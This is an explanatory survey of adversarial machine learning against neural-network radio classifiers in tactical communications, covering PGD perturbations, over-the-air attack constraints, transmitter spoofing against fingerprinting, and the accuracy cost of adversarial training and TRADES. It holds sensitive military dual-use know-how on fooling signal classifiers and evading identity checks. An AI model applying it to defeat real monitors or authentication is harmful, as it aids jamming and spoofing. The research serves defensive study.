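# Adversarial robustness of machine learning in tactical radio communications, and why defences from computer vision fit it badly

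## Neural networks in military radios and how they are fooled

Radio frequency machine learning (RFML) applies machine learning to received radio signals, often to the raw samples that a digital receiver records. It can recognise a signal's modulation (how it encodes data), identify the transmitter, or detect which parts of the spectrum are in use. Engineers long built such recognisers by hand, using statistical properties known to differ between signal types. Deep neural networks instead learn the distinguishing features from labelled examples. Products already used them for modulation recognition by 2020, according to the survey *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020).

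Wong and colleagues list several military uses for neural networks in radio: jamming and anti-jamming, eavesdropping, locating emitters, and demodulating an adversary's transmissions. But a small, deliberately computed disturbance can make a network misclassify an input that it would otherwise get right. This weakness is best known from computer vision, which has also supplied the best-known defences. *HyperAdv*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, De Lucia and colleagues at Northeastern University, the US Army Research Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory, argues that those defences do not suit tactical radio. Its argument rests on four premises, which make sense only with some background on signals, attacks and test data.

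### Samples, decibels and noise

A transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude and phase of a carrier wave. A digital receiver removes the carrier and records what is left as a stream of I/Q samples, each a pair of numbers called in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q). Each pair is a point on a plane. Its distance from the centre is the wave's amplitude at that instant, and its angle is the phase. For example, the sample I = 0.6, Q = 0.8 has a power of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 and a phase of about 53 degrees.

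A common type of digital modulation scheme uses an agreed set of such points. BPSK has two opposite points, so each transmitted symbol carries one bit. QPSK has four points and carries two bits per symbol, and 16QAM has sixteen and carries four.

Noise shifts every point from its intended position. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers express it in decibels (dB) by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. If the signal in the example has power 1 and the noise has power 0.1, the ratio is 10 and the SNR is 10 dB. At 0 dB the signal and noise are equally strong. At −20 dB the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal, and at +30 dB it is a thousand times weaker. Schemes with many closely packed points need a high SNR because even a small shift can make the receiver mistake one point for its neighbour.

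### What a network does with a window of samples

Modulation classification means identifying a signal's modulation scheme without being told it. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, showed that a convolutional network, a design taken from image recognition, could do this from raw samples and beat hand-built features, especially at low SNR. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017), in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, used a larger network. They cut the signal into windows of 1,024 samples and fed each window to the network as a 2 × 1,024 grid of numbers. The first layer slides 64 short filters along the window, each responding to a local pattern in the wave. A pooling step then halves the length by keeping the stronger of each pair of neighbouring responses. After seven such rounds, 64 × 8 numbers remain. Three more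 layers turn these into a score for each of 24 modulation schemes. The scores add up to one, and the highest is the answer. The network has 257,099 trainable weights, which is small by the standards of image recognition.

For comparison, O'Shea and colleagues built a conventional classifier that reduced each window to 28 statistics and fed them to an ensemble of decision trees. On eleven fairly easy schemes at high SNR, it reached 94.6% accuracy, against 98.3% for the convolutional network and 99.8% for a residual network, a design with connections that skip layers. Each doubling of the window length added about three percentage points, with little improvement beyond 512 or 1,024 samples. Short windows matter because a scanning receiver may catch only a brief burst.

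Radio fingerprinting uses much the same kind of network to identify individual transmitters from the small, consistent distortion that each one's amplifier and other circuits leave on the signal. Wong and colleagues note that this distortion differs even between units of the same model made side by side, and that military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than cheap connected devices because better hardware distorts less. In modulation classification, these differences are a nuisance, because the network should give the same answer whichever unit is transmitting.

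The term "spectrum sensing" has two meanings in this literature. Wong and colleagues use it for the whole family of tasks, while Zhang and colleagues list it beside signal classification and fingerprinting, which leaves only the narrower task of working out which channels are occupied. Some detectors do this by converting the samples into a waterfall plot, a picture of signal power over time and frequency, and running image recognition on it.

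Radios and their operators act on the outputs of these classifiers, which gives somebody a reason to corrupt them. A radio that knows which channels are free can move to one. An operator who sees a waveform that no friendly system uses can suspect a jammer, and an eavesdropper needs to know a signal's modulation to demodulate it. A radio network can also refuse a transmitter whose fingerprint does not match the identity it claims. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh et al., 2020) shows an example in which a small perturbation makes a classifier label a QPSK signal as 16QAM. A receiver that acted on that label would read four bits from each symbol when the sender had encoded two.

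### How an attack works

An adversarial perturbation is a small disturbance computed to make a model err. Given a signal x with true label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a small perturbation δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Attackers usually find δ by adapting the method used to train the network. Training computes a loss L, which is large when the network is wrong, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 2,048 numbers in a 1,024-sample window would raise the loss.

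Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, takes repeated small steps along that gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ₚ ), where gₜ = ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)

Here xₜ is the perturbed signal after t steps, α is the step size, and dividing by the norm ‖gₜ‖ₚ makes the step length independent of how steep the loss happens to be. The projection Π pulls the result back whenever it strays too far from the original signal. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 0.05 for every I and every Q value. (With a limit of this per-value kind, many implementations step by the sign of each gradient component instead of dividing by a norm.)

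If the signal has power 1, as in the earlier example, a limit of 0.05 gives the perturbation a power of at most 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Its perturbation-to-signal ratio, the power of the perturbation over the power of the signal in decibels, is then at most about −23 dB, though a different scaling of the samples would change this figure. Ordinary noise at an SNR of 10 dB has power 0.1, twenty times as much. Noise spreads its power randomly over all directions, and the network has been trained on it, whereas the perturbation concentrates its power in the few directions that cause errors.

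Zhang and colleagues trained a plain, undefended convolutional network to classify 24 modulation schemes. Its accuracy was 94.20% on unmodified signals, but fell to 8.54% after five PGD steps and 3.72% after ten, slightly below the 4.2% expected from random guessing. On average the attack needed 3.31 steps to succeed.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on signals that nobody has attacked, here 94.20%. Robust accuracy is accuracy on signals perturbed by a stated attack of stated strength. A robust accuracy figure is incomplete without those details, because the same network scores 8.54% or 3.72% depending on how long the attacker kept going.

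The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the number of steps. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's outputs, and commonly trains a surrogate, a stand-in model fitted to those outputs, then attacks the surrogate and relies on the same perturbation to fool the original too. Adesina and colleagues point out that an adversary cannot query a distant receiver's classifier like an online image service, and has to infer its outputs from what the radios do next. The perturbation must also travel over the air, which weakens and distorts it. Zhang and colleagues present their results as a worst case because they gave their attacker the weights and a perfect channel.

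An adaptive attack is computed against the whole system, including its defence. Suppose a designer puts a noise filter in front of a classifier. An attack computed on the classifier alone may fail because the filter removes it, while one computed on the filter and classifier together may succeed. Robust accuracy measured with the first attack can therefore be high even when an adaptive attack would succeed. White-box access to the classifier's weights does not make a test adaptive if the attack ignores the filter.

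### The RadioML datasets

Most published results on attacking and defending modulation classifiers use two public datasets. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) introduced the first RadioML collections as a common baseline for comparing techniques. The 2017 work on over-the-air classification led to a larger one.

| | RadioML 2016.10A | RadioML 2018.01A |
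|---|---|---|
| Modulation schemes | 11 (8 digital, 3 analogue) | 24 (19 digital, 5 analogue) |
| Window length | 128 I/Q samples | 1,024 I/Q samples |
| SNR range | −20 to +18 dB, in 2 dB steps | −20 to +30 dB, in 2 dB steps |
| Number of windows | 220,000 | about 2.56 million |
| Windows per scheme and SNR level | 1,000 | 4,096 |

The 2016 signals are entirely synthetic. Software encoded the works of Shakespeare for the digital schemes and audio recordings for the analogue ones, then added simulated noise, fading and clock errors. Sadeghi and Larsson chose the 2016 set for *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), an early attack on a radio classifier, because both the data and the code of a matching network were public. A 2022 survey, *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, found that most research in the field used RadioML 2016.10A.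 *HFEMCNet*, a September 2026 paper on a compact classifier, still uses both sets as benchmarks.

DeepSig, the company that distributes the files, now offers them without support for historical and educational use, and recommends that researchers create their own datasets from real data.

The most detailed criticism of the RadioML datasets comes from Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022) in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*. They had built a rival dataset, which gave them a reason to look for faults. Neither RadioML set has a fixed split between training and test data, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. In the 2016 set, the simulated channel effects start from the same random seed for every modulation scheme, so a network may learn to undo one shared channel instead of learning what distinguishes the signals. Both sets include windows at −20 dB that no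 method could classify, and researchers often train on them anyway. Boegner and colleagues also tested EfficientNet, a family of image networks of different sizes, on the 2018 set. The smallest version began memorising the training data immediately. Artificially varying the training signals delayed this, but a much larger version scored no better than the smallest. They concluded that the data were no longer adequate for modern networks.

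It is also unclear how much of the 2018 dataset was transmitted over the air. DeepSig describes it as a mixture of simulated signals and over-the-air recordings. The recordings O'Shea and colleagues describe all had an SNR of roughly 10 dB and were made indoors with two radios practically next to each other. If the file contains no other recordings, everything well above 10 dB must be simulated. This matters for HyperAdv because Zhang and colleagues kept only the stronger signals, 1.08 million windows in all. That count matches the eleven SNR levels from 10 to 30 dB (11 × 24 × 4,096 = 1,081,344), of which at most the lowest could then be mainly real recordings.

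Neural networks are less accurate on real radio signals than on simulated ones, even in an easy laboratory setting. When O'Shea and colleagues trained networks on simulated signals and tested them on real recordings without updating them, accuracy was between 64% and 80%. Retraining the last layers on real recordings recovered about ten percentage points. Their best model reached only 87% over the air even without an attack, compared with 94% in simulation.

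### What "tactical" adds

A tactical radio is one that troops, vehicles or small aircraft carry into the field. It runs on a battery or a vehicle's power supply, and its processor shares a small box with the rest of the radio's hardware. It cannot rely on a link to a data centre to run or retrain a large model. O'Shea and colleagues needed around 14 hours to train their network on the over-the-air recordings, using an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training of that length is feasible before a mission but would be a serious obstacle during one.

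A receiver also has little time to classify a signal. At one million samples per second, a window of 1,024 samples lasts about a millisecond, so a receiver that classifies every window must finish each one before the next is complete.

Military radios operate in harder conditions than those in the laboratory. Platforms move, so reflections and frequency shifts keep changing the signal. The spectrum is crowded, and some transmissions are hostile. The signals of most interest may be faint, but the HyperAdv experiments excluded everything below about 10 dB because networks classify weak signals poorly even without an attack. Commercial radios face some of these difficulties too, but a military radio also faces an opponent with the equipment and motive to attack it.

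Zhang and colleagues refer to the strict requirements of tactical systems but give no figures for them, such as a latency limit, power budget, memory size or minimum clean accuracy.

### The argument in four premises

Three kinds of defence from computer vision figure in the argument. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. Randomised smoothing, the leading way to certify robustness, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority, which yields a provable guarantee. Purification cleans the input with a generative or denoising model before the classifier receives it. The case that Zhang and colleagues make against relying on them comes, with its steps separated, to this:

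1. Adversarial training costs clean accuracy.
2. Certification and purification cost time and computation.
3. Tactical systems can afford neither cost.
4. No existing defence covers wireless tasks in general.

The support for these claims is uneven. Zhang and colleagues did measure the loss of clean accuracy themselves. In their tests, adversarial training raised robust accuracy under five PGD steps from 8.54% to 50.88% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.20% to 66.28%. TRADES, a variant that balances clean and robust accuracy during training, kept 87.55% clean accuracy and reached 46.62% under attack. Clean accuracy fell by 28 points with the first method and by under 7 with TRADES, so the loss depends a good deal on how adversarial training is done.

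The claim about time and computation rests on citations to image research. Zhang and colleagues did not run randomised smoothing or purification on radio signals, and they timed nothing on a radio. They also assert without evidence what tactical systems can tolerate, and their argument depends most on this assertion. If a unit could tolerate a loss of seven points, or a few extra milliseconds, the defences would still be usable.

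The last premise concerns what the field has produced, so it would hold even if every vision defence needed few resources. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is a generalised framework for wireless attacks but no general defence. Their own proposal, a network whose weights change with every query, has not been shown to be a general defence, because they tested it only on modulation classification and left spoofing, in which an attacker imitates a legitimate transmitter, to future work.

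## What an attacker can change in a radio signal

The usual threat model for image classifiers allows the attacker to change each pixel only slightly, so that a person notices nothing. It also assumes that the classifier receives the altered picture exactly as the attacker computed it. The HyperAdv experiments kept this threat model, limiting the change to each I and Q value to 0.05 and assuming a perfect channel. But nobody looks at I/Q samples, so invisibility is not a meaningful limit in radio. And unless the attacker has already broken into the receiver, the perturbation has to travel through the air.

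In radio, the closest equivalent of the human viewer is the intended receiver. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, call a perturbation imperceptible if that receiver's ordinary filters and error-correcting codes can remove it. The bit error rate (BER), the share of bits the receiver decodes wrongly, then stays close to normal. Under this definition, the permitted size of a perturbation depends on the modulation scheme, because one that BPSK tolerates can make 16QAM unreadable.

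### What arrives at the receiver

Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Hacking the Waveform*, describe the general case with two transmitters, one legitimate and one hostile, whose waves add up at the receiver's antenna. With all the noise gathered into one term, the received signal is

z = h_L ∗ x + h_A ∗ δ + w

Here x is the legitimate signal, δ is the perturbation as the attacker transmits it, and w is noise. The channels h_L and h_A describe what happens to each wave on its way, and ∗ stands for convolution:

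(h ∗ x)[n] = h₀·x[n] + h₁·x[n−1] + … + h_(K−1)·x[n−K+1]

Each received sample is a weighted sum of the latest transmitted sample and the K − 1 samples before it. The earlier samples arrive as echoes, for example from buildings and terrain. Each weight is a complex number that scales the wave and rotates its phase. The weights change when the radios or objects around them move, so they stay constant only briefly.

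In an attack on an image, the network receives z = x + δ, the image plus the attacker's perturbation. In radio, the attacker chooses δ, but the network receives h_A ∗ δ, where h_A is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. The simplest channel is a single complex weight, which scales and rotates the perturbation. The attacker can compensate for a weaker perturbation with more power, but a rotation is harder to deal with. The perturbation works because it points along the gradient of the loss, and to a first approximation a rotation by an angle θ relative to the signal leaves only cos θ of its effect. A 60-degree rotation halves the effect, a 90-degree rotation removes it, and beyond 90 degrees the perturbation makes the correct answer more likely. At a carrier frequency of 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so moving the attacker 1.5 cm closer or further away rotates the perturbation by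 90 degrees.

A sender that perturbs its own signal has an easier task, because the signal and the perturbation pass through the same channel. The received signal is h_L ∗ (x + δ) + w, and the phase between signal and perturbation stays as the sender set it.

### How strong a perturbation is

The perturbation-to-signal ratio compares the two powers at the receiver. If the attacker may change each I and each Q value by at most ε, and the signal's average power per sample is P, the ratio is at most

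10 · log₁₀(2ε² / P)

For a signal of power 1, the HyperAdv limit of 0.05 allows a perturbation power of −23 dB, as calculated earlier. This is 13 dB below the noise at an SNR of 10 dB. A limit of 0.16 is about three times as large but allows ten times the power, because power grows with the square of amplitude.

| Limit on each I and Q value | Largest perturbation power (signal = 1) | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Compared with noise at 10 dB SNR | Compared with noise at 30 dB SNR |
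|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | −23.0 dB | 13.0 dB weaker | 7.0 dB stronger |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | −17.0 dB | 7.0 dB weaker | 13.0 dB stronger |
| 0.16 | 0.051 | −12.9 dB | 2.9 dB weaker | 17.1 dB stronger |

Such perturbations can therefore be stronger than the noise. If HyperAdv used the eleven SNR levels from 10 to 30 dB, as its window count suggests, a perturbation at the 0.05 limit is stronger than the noise at four of them, and one at a limit of 0.16 is stronger at nine.

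All these figures assume P = 1, and a different scaling can change them greatly. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) equates a limit of about 0.079 with a perturbation 10 dB below the signal. Its signals are scaled to have energy 1 per symbol, spread over eight samples, so P is one eighth. With P = 1, the same limit would put the perturbation 19 dB below the signal.

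Two published experiments are consistent with a signal power of about 1 in RadioML 2018.01A, the dataset behind HyperAdv, although neither proves it. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller changed values in this dataset by 0.1 and plotted a QPSK window before and after. The two curves were almost indistinguishable by eye, so typical values must be well above 0.1. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) built a perturbation for the same data with a length (the square root of its summed squares) of 8, and found that random noise of the same magnitude hardly affected the classifier. A window of 1,024 samples with power 1 has a length of 32, which would put their perturbation 12 dB below the signal. If each window were instead scaled to a total energy of 1, as in some datasets, the perturbation would be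 64 times as powerful as the signal, and equally strong noise would have drowned out the signal.

If that is right, an attacker needs very little power. Suppose a legitimate radio transmits at 5 watts and the attacker's path to the receiver is equally good. The attacker then needs 25 milliwatts for a ratio of −23 dB, and about a quarter of a watt for the 0.16 limit. Even over a path ten times worse, a handheld radio would have enough power for the HyperAdv perturbation, so the difficulty is getting the right waveform to the receiver.

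### Limits other than power

The first limit on an attacker is that the signal must usually remain decodable. A sender hiding from an eavesdropper needs its message to get through. A hostile third party may also need the message to get through because, as Restuccia and colleagues point out, a receiver that notices interference can change frequency or move. An attacker who does not mind being noticed can ignore the bit error rate, but could also use an ordinary jammer.

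Timing is a second limit on the attacker. A receiver that picks a signal out of a busy band has to estimate when the signal starts, so its windows seldom line up with the ones the attacker used to compute the perturbation. Flowers and colleagues simulated such errors. With a perturbation 12 dB below the signal, shifting the window by four samples raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by up to 20 percentage points. An error in estimating the carrier frequency of only 0.1% of the sample rate also raised accuracy under attack, by about ten points, and hardly changed accuracy on unperturbed signals.

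Attackers also seldom know the data in advance. PGD computes a separate perturbation for every window, so a third party would need to know each window before the legitimate radio sent it. Even a sender that knows its own data has to finish the calculation in time. Sandler and colleagues consider PGD impractical at rates such as 10 million samples per second, where a window of 1,024 samples lasts a tenth of a millisecond. The alternative is a universal perturbation, which the attacker prepares beforehand to work on many different signals, but it is weaker. In simulations by Sandler and colleagues, noise added after the perturbation could completely cancel the effect of a universal one, while PGD still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation.

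Radio hardware also limits what an attacker can change. Flowers and colleagues note that a receiver's front end filters out energy outside its band, that amplifiers distort what they transmit, and that converters round every sample to a fixed set of levels. A perturbation from an image-style attack can contain abrupt jumps, which introduce high frequencies. *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* examines the frequency leakage and glitches that such jumps cause.

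Restuccia and colleagues combine such limits in what they call the Generalized Wireless Adversarial Machine Learning Problem. The attacker looks for a transmission strategy φ that will

maximise Σₛ Σ_c ω_c · f_c(zₛ), subject to g(zₛ) ≤ 0 for every window s

In this expression, zₛ is a received window, after the channels and noise have acted on it, and f_c is the network's score for class c. The weight ω_c is +1 for a class the attacker wants the network to report, −1 for a class to suppress and 0 for the rest. The function g collects the limits, such as a maximum bit error rate and a maximum transmitted energy. The expression sums over windows because the attacker doesn't know the data and needs one strategy that works on many signals. An image-style attack is the special case with one known window, a perfect channel and a single limit on size.

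The formula covers both modulation classification and fingerprinting, and both interference and imitation. Zhang and colleagues contrast general attack frameworks like this one with the lack of a general defence. Such a defence is hard to specify because changing the formula's weights or limits produces a different attacker.

### Who sends the perturbation, and whom robustness helps

An attacker on a vision system is normally an outsider, and the classifier's owner is the one who needs protection. In radio, these roles can be arranged in at least three ways.

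| | Sender hides from an eavesdropper | Third party interferes | Device imitates another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the perturbation | The legitimate sender | A separate transmitter | The imitator |
| Knows the data in advance | Yes | Usually not | Yes, it chooses the message |
| Can align the perturbation with the signal | Yes, when transmitting | Only with outside help | Yes, there is only one signal |
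| Message that must survive | The sender's | The sender's, if the interference is to stay hidden | The imitator's |
| Who benefits from a robust classifier | The eavesdropper or jammer | The classifier's owner | The network that checks identities |

A sender can use an adversarial perturbation, usually a form of attack, to defend itself against a jammer. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller describe a reactive jammer, which listens first and transmits only when it recognises a target. It looks for BPSK because many packets begin with a BPSK-modulated preamble, and corrupting the preamble destroys the whole packet. The sender can perturb its signal so that the jammer's classifier labels BPSK as something else. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller take the jammer's side and develop ways to detect such signals, so in their setting a more robust classifier makes jamming more effective. Flowers and colleagues call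 the sender the adversary but decline to take a side.

Armed forces want their own spectrum monitors to withstand perturbations and their own transmissions to defeat an opponent's monitors. Any published defence that protects their monitors may also help an opponent's eavesdroppers.

A third party can also be friendly or hostile. Sandler and colleagues suggest that one well-equipped drone could transmit a perturbation on behalf of a whole swarm whose other members carry simpler radios. Flowers and colleagues call this "cover". A hostile transmitter could use the same technique to blind a monitor. If the monitor keeps updating its network on incoming signals, the interference could also affect what the network learns.

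Imitation mainly concerns fingerprinting, the subject of more recent work such as *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025). The imitator controls its entire waveform but has to hide the marks that its own amplifier and oscillator leave on the signal.

### What hiding costs the sender

Flowers and colleagues measured both sides of the sender's trade-off in simulation. Their eavesdropper used a convolutional network trained on RadioML 2016.10A, and the sender knew the network's weights. The sender computed each perturbation with a single gradient step, a simpler attack than PGD. They first fed perturbed signals directly into the network. A perturbation 10 dB below the signal pushed accuracy below random guessing, and ordinary noise had to be 8 dB stronger than the perturbation to lower accuracy as much.

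They also trained networks on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest window gave the best accuracy, in line with the earlier results of O'Shea and colleagues. Once the perturbation was stronger than 15 dB below the signal, the order reversed and the shortest window did best. A longer window gives the network more evidence, but it also lets the attacker change more values.

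The next experiment simulated transmission through noise, with a friendly receiver decoding the message. BPSK was the easiest modulation to hide. At an SNR above 15 dB, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero with no noticeable increase in bit errors. At 10 dB SNR, a perturbation 8 dB below the signal required about 2 dB more transmit power, roughly 1.6 times as much, to keep the same bit error rate. An eavesdropper with a 10 dB SNR still recognised the signal a fifth of the time. QPSK needed about 4 dB more power, or 2.5 times as much, to bring the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20%.

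Denser modulation schemes suffered far more bit errors. With 8PSK, which has eight constellation points, a perturbation 8 dB weaker than the signal caused errors even without noise. With 16QAM, a perturbation 4 dB weaker than the signal corrupted about 16% of bits, which in many cases hurt the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper. These simulations included noise but no echoes or fading, and assumed that the friendly receiver was perfectly synchronised.

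Two related proposals try to reduce the harm that a sender's perturbation does to its own communication. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) has the transmitter modify its symbols to defeat an intruder's classifier while limiting bit errors, and examines the trade-off with the rate of the error-correcting code. In *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020), the sender and friendly receiver share a secret key that lets the receiver undo the perturbation. To remove an added perturbation completely, the receiver must know how much the channel has weakened the signal. Changing the signal with a filter that the receiver can invert avoids using transmit power on a separate perturbation.

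Sandler and colleagues, working under a US Navy contract, used real radios to test attacks in which the sender perturbs its own signal. Two software-defined radios stood 4 to 16 feet apart and used a 5 GHz carrier, mostly with a clear line of sight. The team computed universal perturbations in advance, some of them specific to a modulation scheme. The perturbations worked over the air only when the computation allowed for random phase rotations.

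Moving from simulation to a 4-foot radio link lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on perturbed ones. Increasing the distance to 16 feet weakened the signal by 11.8 dB but changed accuracy by less than 1%, so the perturbations remained effective across that range.

The RadioML files do not include the transmitted bits, so Sandler and colleagues generated their own signals to measure decoding errors. With the perturbation 14 dB below the signal, the average bit error rate was less than one percentage point higher than with random noise of equal power. Random noise also causes errors, so this difference does not capture all the errors that the perturbation adds to the sender's transmission. A cable linked the two radios' clocks, which removed the frequency offsets that had hampered the attack in simulations by Flowers and colleagues.

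### What a third party can do through its own channel

The full equation applies to a separate transmitter, which has its own unknown channel, h_A. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues compared attackers who knew different amounts about that channel in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020). They simulated fading, loss with distance and obstruction, and attacked a network trained on RadioML 2016.10A at an SNR of 10 dB. When the attacker ignored the channel, as in earlier work by Sadeghi and Larsson, a low-power perturbation had almost no effect. An attacker who knew the channel exactly could lower accuracy substantially at the same power.

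Knowing the channel helped an attacker more than knowing the current signal. An attacker who knew the channel but not the current signal, and prepared a universal perturbation from 40 previously recorded signals, did better than one who knew the signal but only the channel's statistics. Not knowing the model also weakened the attack. An attacker who knew only the channel's statistics and trained a surrogate with the target model's architecture still had some success. With a different architecture, the attack did about as well at high power as one that ignored the channel.

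Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver elsewhere, because it reached the second through a different channel. But they also computed a single perturbation that fooled two receivers at once, given knowledge of both channels, so a force that compares the outputs of several monitors could still be fooled.

The weak point in these results is how the attacker would learn the signal path to the target. A radio can estimate the path to another radio by listening to its transmissions, because a path behaves much the same in both directions at a given frequency. This does not work against a monitor that only receives, because it transmits nothing. Kim and colleagues also assumed that the perturbation arrived synchronised with the signal.

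Restuccia and colleagues did not assume perfect alignment in their simulations, but they gave the attacker the model's weights. Their modulation classifier, trained on RadioML 2018.01A, was 60% accurate before the attack. Interference cut this accuracy by about two-thirds without fading, and by half with fading and a strong path from the attacker to the receiver. They also attacked a fingerprinting network for 500 WiFi devices. For some of the devices the network recognised best, accuracy fell from 70% to 20%.

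Sandler and colleagues also sent the perturbation from a second radio, with random delays so that it could not be synchronised with the signal. The perturbation was only moderately less effective than when the same device sent both.

In 2023, Liu, Xu and colleagues presented RAFA (Radio Frequency Attack) in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*. RAFA is a hardware platform built for an attacker who is not synchronised with the legitimate device and whose perturbation is distorted by the channel. The team tested it on two existing machine-learning approaches to communication and wireless sensing. They describe RAFA as the first hardware attack platform of its kind, although Restuccia and colleagues and Sandler and colleagues had already attacked classifiers with real radios.

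### Replay and learned imitation

The best-known evidence that the channel obstructs attackers is a replay test by Restuccia and colleagues. They trained a network to tell apart five radios of the same model, all sending the same WiFi signal in an office. It identified the genuine radios 59% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Five other radios then tried to pass as the genuine ones. Using their own waveforms, they succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance. When they replayed recordings of the genuine radios, the rate rose only to 30%.

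Restuccia and colleagues attribute this failure to the channel, but their experiment does not isolate that cause. The recording passed through the eavesdropper's receiver and then the attacking radio's transmitter, and both add imperfections of the kind a fingerprinting network detects. The 30% should also be compared with the original's 59%, since even a perfect copy would probably have done no better.

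They then gave the attacker a trainable filter that modified its WiFi signal before transmission, and adjusted the filter according to the classifier's response. With a tight limit on the filter's coefficients, the classifier put every signal in the same class and the attack failed. Loosening the limit raised the success rate to 79%, and loosening it further with a filter 20 samples long raised it to 97%. The imitators could receive the intended label far more often than the genuine radios did because the filter was optimised directly for the classifier's score and did not need to reproduce a real device.

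This was a black-box attack because the attacker had no access to the classifier's weights, but it did receive the classifier's scores for all classes after each transmission. Restuccia and colleagues suggest that an attacker in the field could instead use acknowledgements, which a receiver sends to confirm that a packet has arrived. An acknowledgement carries only one bit of information and may depend on things other than the classifier, so training would probably be much slower. A passive monitor would send no acknowledgements. The researchers report that signal distortion remained small, but give no bit error rate for this test.

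### How far the channel protects the receiver

The radio channel does stop the kind of attack that works on images. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, a perturbation computed without accounting for the channel had almost no effect at low power. Small errors in timing or frequency weakened the perturbation in Flowers and colleagues' simulations. The replay result also supports this, subject to the reservations above.

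But attackers who allowed for the channel did much better, and they did not always need to measure it. Sandler and colleagues designed their perturbations in advance to tolerate unknown phases and delays, and the perturbations survived a real link. The channel therefore makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to accept a weaker effect, use more power or gather more information. It is not a reliable defence, since it offers least protection against an opponent who prepares carefully.

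The size of that effect in the field is unknown. The tests by Restuccia and colleagues and by Sandler and colleagues used stationary radios over short distances, and each gave the attacker some help, such as a shared clock or the classifier's scores. Moving vehicles would make the channel change faster, which would favour the receiver, but a sender hiding from an eavesdropper would lose little because its perturbation travels with its signal.

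In the worst case that Zhang and colleagues tested, the attacker had the weights, the exact signal and a perfect channel, which is more than any of the over-the-air attackers had. A tactical system may therefore need less protection against such precise perturbations than their robust accuracy figures suggest, and may not have to give up as much clean accuracy.

Their attacker's perturbation was far weaker than the worst case, though. If the signals have power 1, it was at most −23 dB relative to the signal. Sandler and colleagues used −14 dB in their decoding test, which is about eight times as powerful, and Flowers and colleagues hid a BPSK signal with a perturbation at −8 dB, over thirty times as powerful. A defence that withstands a perfectly delivered perturbation at −23 dB could still fail against a cruder one at −8 dB, which a sender using BPSK can tolerate.

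## The cost of robustness in ordinary accuracy

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training cost far more clean accuracy than TRADES did, because the two methods minimise different quantities.

### What the two methods minimise

Ordinary training chooses the weights W that minimise the average loss L. For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3.

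Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the most harmful perturbed version of each signal:

min_W E[ max_δ L(f_W(x + δ), y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and +ε

E is the average over the training signals x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD carries out approximately. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. Because the weights have changed, the next round of training needs new perturbations.

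This objective has no separate term for the clean signal. The clean loss can't exceed the maximum loss, because δ = 0 is within the limit, but lowering it below that maximum doesn't reduce the objective.

TRADES adds a term for the clean signal:

min_W E[ L(f_W(x), y) + β · max_δ D_KL( f_W(x) ‖ f_W(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean signal. The second measures how far a perturbation can move the network's scores. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), where pₖ is the score for class k before the perturbation and qₖ the score after it. If two scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. If they swap places, it is 1.76. The second term does not use the true label y, so it penalises any change in the scores, whether or not the original answer was correct. When the constant β is 0, TRADES is ordinary training, and a larger β gives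 stability more weight.

### The measured loss and the break-even point

Zhang and colleagues trained the same network in three ways, each for 50 passes through the data, and then attacked each version with ten PGD steps.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean points lost | Points gained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.20% | 3.72% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 66.28% | 50.42% | 27.92 | 46.70 |
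| TRADES | 87.55% | 43.16% | 6.65 | 39.44 |

An adversarially trained network makes almost six times as many errors on clean signals as an ordinary network, and one trained with TRADES makes about twice as many. At a million samples per second, a receiver that classifies every window would make about 57 errors a second with the ordinary network, 122 with the TRADES network and 329 with the adversarially trained network.

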